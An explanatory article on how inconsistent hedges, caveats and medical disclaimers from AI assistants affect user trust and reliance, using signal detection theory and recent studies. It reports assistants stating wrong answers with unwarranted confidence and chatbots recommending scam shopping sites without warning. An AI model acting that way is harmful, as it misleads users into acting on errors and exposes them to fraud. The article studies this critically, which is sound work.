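# How inconsistent warnings affect trust in and reliance on AI assistants

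## What an inconsistent warning is and how much a warning tells you

AI assistants such as chatbots and coding agents make mistakes, and some of those mistakes come with a warning. A warning here means any signal that an answer or a situation may be wrong or dangerous. It can be a hedge (a word such as "might" inside the answer), a caveat at the end, an alarm, or a prompt asking the user to approve a risky step. People use warnings to decide what to check, and they also use the absence of warnings, since an answer with no caveat seems to need no checking. Psychologists and engineers studied how people respond to warnings long before chatbots existed, mostly with alarms in cockpits, cars and control rooms, and much of what we know about unreliable warnings comes from that work.

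A user might ask an assistant two questions about drug interactions. The first answer carries a warning that it may be wrong, so the user checks it. The second has no warning, so the user acts on it. If both answers were equally likely to be wrong, the user acted sensibly both times but was unprotected against an error in the second.

Wrong answers often carry no warning. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models anyone can download) 142 factual questions and checked the replies for hedges. About 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and about 11% of the right answers had one. The study did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so some of the wrong answers counted as unhedged did contain a weak signal.

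A warning is inconsistent if it sometimes fails to appear when the risk is present or sometimes appears when the risk is absent. Probably every real warning system is inconsistent in this sense, so the label is of little use without knowing how a particular warning fails and how often.

### How warnings go wrong

The most obvious failures are the false warning, which appears on a good answer, and the missed warning, which fails to appear on a bad one. Users can discover a false warning by checking the flagged answer, but a missed warning stays hidden until someone checks an answer that didn't seem to need checking, or until the error causes damage.

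Whether a warning is false depends on which risk it refers to, and this is often vague. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, searched models' replies to medical questions and images for disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The models included these more often for high-risk images, such as mammograms suggestive of cancer, than for low-risk ones. This pattern reflects how ill the patient may be, which need not match how likely the model is to have misread the image. A user who takes a disclaimer as a comment on the model's reading of the image will draw the wrong conclusion.

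Warnings can also vary with things that don't affect the risk, such as who is asking. Sadi's team posed 50 safety questions (such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia) with different introductions. A caveat appeared in 90.8% of answers to an anonymous user, 99.2% for a self-described patient, 94.4% for a physician and 89.6% for a researcher. The patient's introduction mentioned a new prescription, which may itself call for caution, so Sadi and colleagues don't attribute the difference to being a patient. More generally, a patient and a pharmacologist may face different risks from the same answer, and different caveats are then correct, so only cases with similar risks ought to get the same warning.

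The user's wording matters too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when users wrote in anxious terms or when the scenario was more severe, which is roughly when users would most want an explanation. Sometimes the warning instead stays the same when the risk changes. *Wrong with Confidence* used 142 factual questions, each of which also had a version with the key reference removed, such as "this chief" in place of Geronimo. On these stripped versions, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52%, compared with 39% on the full questions, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge barely changed (27% compared with 22%, a difference that could be due to chance).

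Warnings and refusals also vary by model. For one set of chest X-rays, Sharma and colleagues found a disclaimer in 68.8% of replies from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and in none from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok 3. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a study of questions about eating disorders, found that a false claim of professional authority made Qwen much more likely to give risky dietary advice, while Gemma still mostly refused.

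Even the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran each prompt ten times. When asked about Linux file permissions, Gemini 3.1 recommended stricter settings for private data in one run and left the looser defaults in place in another. Both answers scored 9 or higher for quality. A user sees only one answer and can't know that the stricter advice appeared or was missing by chance.

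Warnings also change over time. Sharma found that the share of answers to text questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the count excludes simple advice to see a doctor, so the true drop in cautious language may be smaller. Even so, what a user learned in 2022 about the meaning of a missing disclaimer would have been badly out of date by 2025.

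### Why a pattern is better than luck

Two assistants can miss the same share of errors but differ in how well a user can compensate. Suppose one never warns about medication and the other omits one warning in five at random. A user who notices the first assistant's gap can check every medication answer and trust answers without warnings on other topics. Even with long experience, a user of the second can learn only how often it omits warnings, not which answers should have had one.

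Some gaps in warnings follow a pattern. In Sharma's test, GPT-3.5 Turbo attached a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of its answers on medication safety.

Older research on automation supports the general point. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of several decades of work, reports that a small fault with unpredictable results hurt operators' trust more than a large fault of constant size. Trust could recover from a lasting fault once operators understood it and found a workaround. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the AI player was rigged to fail under strange but fixed conditions, for example whenever an enemy stood in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who worked out the rule used their own units to lure enemies out of that quadrant. The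 paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable but unpredictable one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) makes this idea more exact. It defines an AI's "error boundary" as the line between the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. The boundary is easier to learn when it depends on few features and the errors near it are less random. The same should be true of the line between cases that get a warning and cases that don't, though the paper's experiments were about errors, not warnings.

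But users don't always learn a pattern that can be learned. In the experiment in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people judged whether blood vessels in videos were stalled or flowing, with help from an AI. Some participants had an AI tuned to do better on stalled vessels, and some had one tuned to do better on flowing vessels. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know, or weren't sure they knew, what types of errors the AI made. Whichever version they had used, most believed it erred equally on both types of vessel. To learn a regular pattern, users also need feedback and enough reason to look for it.

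### Trust, reliance and silence

Writers on automation have used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions. Lee and See define it as an attitude, the expectation that a system or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on the system's output or actions. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, available time and self-confidence. A programmer who distrusts an agent's code may still merge it because reviewing it would take hours.

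Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They link these to misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting it), terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in *Humans and Automation* (1997). With an AI assistant, over-reliance means accepting wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting correct output.

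Someone who puts 80% trust in every answer from an assistant that is right 80% of the time has the right overall level of trust but doesn't know which answers to check. Lee and See therefore also require that trust differ as much as the system's capability differs (resolution) and that it attach to particular functions and moments (specificity). Calibrated trust in this fuller sense is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. The main purpose of a warning is to give users the detail they need to make that distinction.

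There are also two ways of depending on a warning. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed the distinction after an experiment with a simulated production task, and Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, worked it out further. Compliance is acting on a warning when one appears. The other response is taking no precaution because no warning appeared. Alarm researchers call this simply "reliance", which invites confusion with reliance in the broad sense, so "reliance on silence" is a safer name. (The labels are slippery even among specialists. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, use them the other way round.)

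The user with the two drug questions complied with the caveat on the first answer and relied on the absence of one on the second. Whether either was wise depends on numbers the user probably does not have.

### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe those numbers. For any answer there are four possible outcomes:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
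| **Answer is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Answer is right** | False warning | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that carry a warning, and the false-warning rate is the share of right answers that carry one. Neither rate means much alone, since an assistant that warned about everything would have a perfect hit rate.

To see how the two rates hang together, imagine that the assistant computes a doubt score for each answer and warns whenever the score passes a threshold. Wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong answers and also flags more right ones. How far apart the groups lie is a separate matter, and the theory measures it with d′ ("d-prime"), also called sensitivity:

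d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-warning rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. An assistant that warns on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. If it warned on the same proportion of right and wrong answers, its d′ would be zero.

Zuniga's team built four alarms that all had a d′ of about 2.32 and differed only in their threshold. The one with the lowest threshold caught 91% of the events it was meant to catch and sounded falsely in 15% of the other cases. The corresponding rates for the others were 85% and 10%, 75% and 5%, and 67% and 3%. Alarms with the same d′ can therefore seem like very different machines to the people who work with them.

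Improving d′ is usually harder than moving a threshold. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which shares its main title with Bansal's earlier paper, makes a similar point about AI confidence scores. Developers can often rescale the scores after training to match the model's real accuracy, but getting a model to give its right answers higher scores than its wrong ones typically requires changing the architecture or the training.

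The hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* were poor at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones. They appeared on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

### What a warning is worth when errors are rare

Hit rates start from the truth and ask whether a warning appeared. A user is in the opposite position, looking at a warning (or at none) and wondering about the truth. Two other quantities answer that:

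PPV = hits ÷ (hits + false warnings)

NPV = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

The positive predictive value, PPV, is the chance that an answer is wrong given that it carries a warning. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the chance that an answer is right given that it carries none. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, spell out what follows for a rational user: compliance should depend on PPV alone and reliance on silence on NPV alone. (Real users do not keep them so neatly apart, as laboratory experiments show.)

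Both values depend on the base rate, meaning how common wrong answers are before anyone considers the warnings. Write b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-warning rate, and Bayes' theorem gives

PPV = bH ÷ [bH + (1 − b)F]

NPV = (1 − b)(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − b)(1 − F) + b(1 − H)]

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and puts warnings on 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The table compares a version that is wrong 40% of the time with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

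| | 40% of answers wrong | 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a warning (hits) | 320 | 40 |
| Wrong answers without one (misses) | 80 | 10 |
| Right answers with a warning (false warnings) | 60 | 95 |
| Right answers without one (correct silences) | 540 | 855 |
| PPV | 84% | 30% |
| NPV | 87% | 99% |

The hit rate, the false-warning rate and d′ are the same in both columns. The better assistant gives more false warnings, 95 against 60, because it gives more right answers that can be wrongly flagged. With these rates, a warning multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by eight (80% divided by 10%), so half of warnings are false when one answer in nine is wrong, and most are false when the error rate is lower.

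This effect has long been known in other fields. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997) points out that even a sensitive collision alarm with a low false-alarm rate will mostly sound when no crash is coming, because crashes are so rare. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, a facial-recognition system in Wales flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals and was wrong about 2,297 of them, a PPV of 7%. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of the disuse of automation to false alarms, and many of those alarms to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

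Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used the effect to design their experiments. By changing only how often faults occurred, they raised an alarm's PPV from 0.1 to 0.9, while its NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41. They also suggest that people who work with an alarm can roughly learn its PPV and NPV from experience, but not its underlying hit and false-alarm rates. This matters for AI assistants because a developer who tests the new version finds the same 80% hit rate and 10% false-alarm rate as before and concludes that the warnings work as well as ever, even though the share of warnings that a user finds justified has fallen from five in six to three in ten.

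A warning that is usually false can still be worth heeding. In the 5% case, a warning raises the chance of an error from 5% to 30%. If a check always finds the error, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile when the error would be more than about three and a half times as bad as having to do the check, compared with more than 86 times for an unflagged answer. A user who ignores the warnings because most are false loses this information about which answers to check. This mistake is easy to make because each false warning takes some effort and users don't see the odds.

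So an assistant that becomes more accurate while its warning policy stays the same will eventually give mostly false warnings. Raising the threshold for a warning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If 5% of answers were wrong, the alarm that warns most often among those Zuniga and colleagues built would have a PPV of 24%. The one that warns least often would have a PPV of 54% but would miss nearly four times as many errors.

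Model developers appear to have changed their warning policies. Across the medical images in Sharma's study, more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). It makes sense to warn less as errors fall, but the remaining disclaimers need to appear on the wrong answers, and by 2025 hardly any remained. If 5% of answers are wrong and only 1% carry a disclaimer, at least four in five wrong answers have no disclaimer, however well the disclaimers are placed.

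## How consistently AI assistants warn today

Researchers can test how consistently an assistant warns users by asking it questions with known answers, grading the replies, and counting how many of the wrong ones and how many of the right ones carry a warning. They don't tell the assistant to state its confidence, because they want to learn what a user sees by default.

### Hedges on factual answers

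Sadi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two models from Google (Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) and one each from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b), Alibaba (Qwen3-Next) and Nvidia (Nemotron 3 Super). Each model got the 142 questions in both forms, complete and with the key reference missing. Leaving aside replies that only asked for clarification or declined to answer, the models gave 1,169 answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

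| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hedge** | 128 | 72 |
| **No hedge** | 390 | 579 |

The hit rate of 24.7% and the false-warning rate of 11.1% give d′ = −0.68 − (−1.22) = 0.54, about a quarter of the d′ for the alarms that Zuniga's team built.

Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2% of the time, compared with 44% of answers overall. So a hedge was a good reason to check an answer, but answers without one were only slightly less likely to be wrong than average.

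Sadi's team also reports an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer shows more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The score is low mainly because of ties. At the rates above, only the wrong answer is hedged in 22% of such pairs, and only the right answer in 8%. The other 70% are ties, because both answers are hedged or neither is. This gives an AUROC of 0.57. The published figure differs slightly because it also separates plain statements from emphatic ones (those with words like "definitely"). If the models expressed doubt on a fine scale with the same d′, ties would be rare and the AUROC would be about 0.65, which is still weak.

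These hedges multiply the odds of an error by only 2.2 (24.7% divided by 11.1%). If an assistant were wrong 5% of the time, about 10% of its hedged answers and about 4% of its unhedged answers would be wrong.

The models also differed. Gemma 3 left 81% of its wrong answers unhedged and Gemma 4 left 61%, although their error rates on the complete questions were similar (42% and 39%). Someone who switched from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 would see hedges on about twice the share of wrong answers. That is an improvement only if hedges on right answers didn't rise just as much, since a model that hedges more readily would do so on both right and wrong answers.

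Sometimes the question itself is flawed, and the useful warning is to point that out. A model that answers a question with a missing reference has to guess what the user meant. Only 27 of 471 such answers (5.7%) stated the guess or noted that something was missing. Commercial assistants can make similar mistakes. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. According to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, ChatGPT gave confident advice without pointing out that the allowance is £20,000.

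The results from the five open-weight models may not apply to the assistants most people use. Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level and asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedges. The questions were short and came from trivia sets, exams and a collection of common misconceptions. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, which inflated the error rate. Deciding what counts as a hedge also takes judgement. The two raters at first agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement) and reached full agreement only after re-reading the definitions and scoring again.

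### Hedges and a model's own confidence

Researchers studying closed models have mostly tested whether the models' hedges match their own confidence. Even if a model used "perhaps" unusually, the word could still be useful if the model always used it at the same level of confidence, because users could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the repeat answers contradicted the sentence. If two in ten did, they put the model's confidence at 80%. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences containing a phrase such as "I think" to find the model's usual confidence when it used that phrase.

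GPT-5's confidence differed from the usual level for the phrase it used by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind and 26 points on other kinds of questions. So a user who had learned what "I think" means on one task would often misread it on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gaps were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but all its phrases corresponded to nearly the same level of confidence, so users could learn little from which one it chose.

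Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order from task to task, largely because sentences with no hedge ranked as more confident than the rest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it also fell clearly for most other models. A user can therefore learn more from whether a hedge appears than from which hedge the model uses.

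These models had instructions to hedge when uncertain, so the study can't show how often they would hedge without them. The study also measures confidence by how consistently a model gives the same answer, so a model that repeats the same error every time counts as fully confident.

An AI assistant that turns numbers into words can use the same wording every time and still give users little idea of how far to trust an estimate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested nine models by giving them 100 probability estimates for an event such as a flood. The models picked one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrases for the same numbers, and its likelihood phrases followed the numbers almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 on a scale where 1 is best. Its certainty phrases scored only 0.37, and no model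 scored above 0.40. The models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" however much the estimates varied. The scoring was strict, because models lost points for avoiding extreme phrases, but even with another measure of uncertainty GPT-5.4 scored only 0.57.

### Medical disclaimers

Studies of medical disclaimers mostly count warnings without marking the answers. They show how often assistants warn, but not how well.

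Sharma and colleagues found that the share of text answers with disclaimers fell gradually between 2022 and 2025, averaging 12.4% in 2023 and 7.5% in 2024. Rates differed widely between developers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash attached a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers, which accounts for most of the 2024 average, while the rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, was 2.5%. The decline is clearer at OpenAI, whose rate fell from 26.3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% with GPT-4, 14.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and zero with GPT-4.5. On mammograms, GPT-4o's rate fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version, although the model's name stayed the same.

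For medical images, Sharma's team reports an average disclaimer rate of 1.05% in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its figures for individual models. Besides its high rate on chest X-rays, Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in its answers for 26.9% of mammograms and 26.0% of skin images. Gemini's rates alone would bring the average for the four 2025 models to about 10%. Image disclaimers seem to have nearly vanished from the OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models but stayed common in Google's.

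A later study seems to show the opposite of a decline. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) put 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if symptoms got worse, and more than 99% had a disclaimer, a referral or both.

Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. Reis included advice to see a doctor, which Sharma left out. Both studies tested Grok 3. None of its text answers had a disclaimer by Sharma's narrower definition, but 89% of its answers in Reis's study unconditionally told the user to see a doctor. The questions also differed, since Sharma's came from common web searches, while the patients in Reis's study described undiagnosed symptoms, to which a referral is a natural reply.

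Reis also found that all four models gave stronger advice in response to more urgent questions, as rated by a doctor and a psychologist. Only 4 of the 160 answers to highly urgent questions lacked a clear recommendation to see a doctor. But the recommendation did little to distinguish urgent cases, because it was also common in answers to low-urgency questions, for which the raters thought online advice was enough at first. The published counts imply that at least 57% of those answers contained it.

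The models were more selective about advising people to get help urgently, but their thresholds differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 gave this advice on 87 of the 227 questions. Only 40 questions were highly urgent, so more than half of these warnings went to less urgent cases. GPT-4o gave it on 23 questions, so at least 17 of the 40 highly urgent cases got only milder advice. A patient used to Claude might wrongly take GPT-4o's milder advice as a sign that the problem could wait.

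GPT-4o also rated the strength of the advice in all the answers, including its own, and its ratings had moderate to substantial agreement with those of two doctors. Reis didn't check whether the medical advice was correct, so it is unclear whether the warnings also matched the chance of an error.

### Warnings about risky shops

In a November 2026 test for missed warnings, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about roughly 151 brands, with questions such as where to buy a brand and what its regional websites are. It then checked the answers for shops that impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold knockoffs. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that there were 6,795 answers and that some of them vouched for the goods.

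*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. This 9% warning rate is far below the 25% of wrong answers that carried a hedge in *Wrong with Confidence*.

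ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that contained a risky shop. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other two together warned in about 3% of theirs. Gemini's users were still safer than ChatGPT's because Gemini showed fewer risky shops. At most 4% of Gemini's answers contained a risky shop with no warning, compared with about 6% of ChatGPT's.

Landymore does not report how often genuine shops drew warnings, so it is unclear how well the warnings separated them from risky ones. Questions about small brands and regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky sites, a pattern shoppers could use.

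Newer models may be better at warning users. The marketing agency Fractl placed an invented company among five real competitors in simulated search results and asked nine models for recommendations. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that six models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs. Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the test, was the only one that consistently left the company out and explained that it could not verify it. A test with one fake company in an artificial setting is weak evidence, but it shows that such a warning is possible.

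### Why warnings vary

One cause is the way developers score models. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) that accuracy-only tests reward guessing. These tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If the tests instead deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and a model would score better by abstaining whenever its chance of being right was below 50%.

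In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong and were generally bad at declining questions they couldn't answer correctly.

The argument explains guessing better than it explains hedging. A test that checks only the final answer gives "probably Apache" the same mark as "Apache", so it doesn't discourage the hedge. The pressure against hedging may instead come from training that favours answers people like. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to favour helpful and decisive answers over expressing uncertainty.

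Training can also make hedges better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence score for each sentence. They rewarded scores that matched how consistently the model repeated the same claim, and strengthened the reward when the model also correctly judged how well its scores matched. Another model then rewrote the text with hedges that fit the scores. The method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning without reducing the models' accuracy. This suggests that poor hedging results at least partly from how developers train models. However, the method matches hedges to the model's confidence, which can be wrong.

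Developers also publish rules on how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. The February 2025 version listed "Express uncertainty" only as a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Guidelines are defaults that context or instructions can override, so two products built on the same model may hedge differently.

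Anthropic's rules discourage routine caveats. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They discuss a rule that would make Claude always recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that a model trained on such a rule might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and that this trait could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

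Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer training models to use good judgement rather than follow fixed rules, though they accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A model that decides case by case may place its caveats better than one that follows a fixed rule, but users then have no fixed pattern to learn.

### Whether fewer caveats would be better

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help a user choose which answers to check, so removing it loses nothing for that purpose and leaves less to read. Reis notes that routine referrals may also lead people to use health care they don't need.

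The argument against removing disclaimers is that some users don't know how often assistants are wrong. Sharma and colleagues argue that users can mistake fluent, authoritative answers for professional advice, and that even a very accurate model is no substitute for a doctor. They want a disclaimer on every medical answer, worded to reflect how serious the case is. Reis likewise calls a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard. A fixed notice can't single out the bad answers, but it could correct a user's general level of trust. Whether it does depends on how people respond, and the evidence on that is mixed.

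These arguments support cutting fixed disclaimers more strongly than cutting hedges. Even with the poor hedging in *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 44% of all answers. A developer who trains a model to sound more decisive may remove the hedges that helped users decide what to check, along with the disclaimers.

If developers keep only a few caveats, these need to go where errors are most likely or most harmful. Medical disclaimers probably weren't distributed this way. Across all the years and models that Sharma's team tested, disclaimers appeared on 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. Mistakes about emergencies and drug interactions can kill, so fewer disclaimers there would make sense only if the models were much more reliable on those topics.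 The study can't show whether they were, because it measured accuracy for the images but not for the text answers.

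## How trust, reliance and calibration are measured

Counts of hedges and disclaimers measure how often assistants warn users, but a warning only protects users who react to it. Researchers study these reactions by asking people how much they trust a system and by recording what they do with its answers. The two methods can give different results, and some common measures can't distinguish users who judge answers well from users who guess.

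Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, and 80 are right. Ann accepts 80 of the 100 at random. Ben also accepts 80, but he is good at spotting the wrong ones.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 16 |
| **Good decisions** | **68** | **92** |

Ann and Ben each accept 80% of the answers from an assistant that is right 80% of the time, so on average their reliance matches its reliability. But Ann accepts 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, while Ben accepts 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Over 100 answers, Ann makes 68 good decisions, because she rejects 16 right answers and only 4 wrong ones. She would make 80 if she accepted everything.

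### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) wrote a trust questionnaire that researchers still use widely. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Most of the others express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score. But a user may reasonably find a chatbot dependable and still be wary of it, and would then score in the middle of the scale, like someone with no opinion. The distrust statements also come first, which may influence the later ratings.

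The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which Ullman and Malle developed with robots in mind, gives several scores. Its original version has 16 words and phrases in four groups: reliable (for example "predictable"), capable ("skilled"), ethical ("principled") and sincere ("candid"). People rate how well each one describes the system or choose "does not fit". Separate scores help in studying warnings because an assistant that expresses doubt may seem less capable but more candid, and a single score could hide both changes. However, words for moral character may make little sense for a machine. If many people choose "does not fit", the sincerity score comes only from those willing to think of a machine as sincere.

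Some newer scales measure trust in AI specifically. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used the Trust in AI Scale, which treats ability, integrity, transparency and vigilance as parts of overall trust. They also used questions from the Trust Of Automated Systems Test, which separates how well people think they understand a system ("I understand the limitations of the system") from how well they think it performs ("The system performs consistently"). The questions on such scales are mostly about the system as a whole, so someone who trusts an assistant's answers but ignores its warnings has no good way to report this.

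Many experimenters use a few questions of their own or borrow them from other fields. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adapted four statements from older research, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." Their AI only labelled hotel reviews as genuine or fake, so it is hard to know what a high rating on that statement would mean. Ratings of the four statements were closely correlated (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is the maximum), but this shows only that the statements measure the same thing, which might be a general liking for the AI rather than trust.

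Ratings also predict behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, but adds that trust and reliance are not linearly related.

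Even an honest rating has a more basic limit. Ann and Ben might both truthfully report that they trust the assistant fairly well.

### Agreement and switching

The simplest behavioural measure is how often a user's decision matches the AI's advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call this the agreement fraction and use it with a second measure, the switch fraction:

Agreement fraction = decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

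Switch fraction = switches to the advice ÷ decisions where the user at first disagreed

A user can agree with an AI without relying on it. If each gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of the questions even if the user never looks at the advice. The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only changes of mind, but it counts switches to wrong answers the same as switches to right ones.

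Schemmer's team therefore split the switches by whether the advice was right. People first answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. This yields two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the user starts wrong, gets right advice and switches to it ÷ all cases where the user starts wrong and gets right advice

RSR = cases where the user starts right, gets wrong advice and resists it ÷ all cases where the user starts right and gets wrong advice

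RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Suppose the 100 questions were yes-or-no, and Ann and Ben had each first given the opposite answer to the assistant's every time. Ann's RAIR is then 64/80, or 80%, and her RSR is 4/20, or 20%. Ben's RAIR is 95% and his RSR is 80%.

These two numbers need to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' results show. Their 199 participants each judged 16 hotel reviews, with AI advice that was right on half of them. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the experimenters picked reviews to include more wrong advice. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

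| | Advice only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The highlights raised RAIR by 9 points, a borderline statistically significant result, but did not clearly change RSR and barely changed average trust. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have missed the effect.

In the advice-only group, people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and to right advice 29.6% of the time. Schemmer's team took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Because the two rates are almost equal, it seems to reflect a general reluctance to change answers more than an ability to tell right advice from wrong.

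*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) proposes a ratio that shows this. It divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so a value of 1 means no discernment. Ann's ratio is 1 and Ben's is 4.75. Calculated from the paper's published averages, the ratio is about 1.05 for the advice-only group and 1.27 for the group with highlights.

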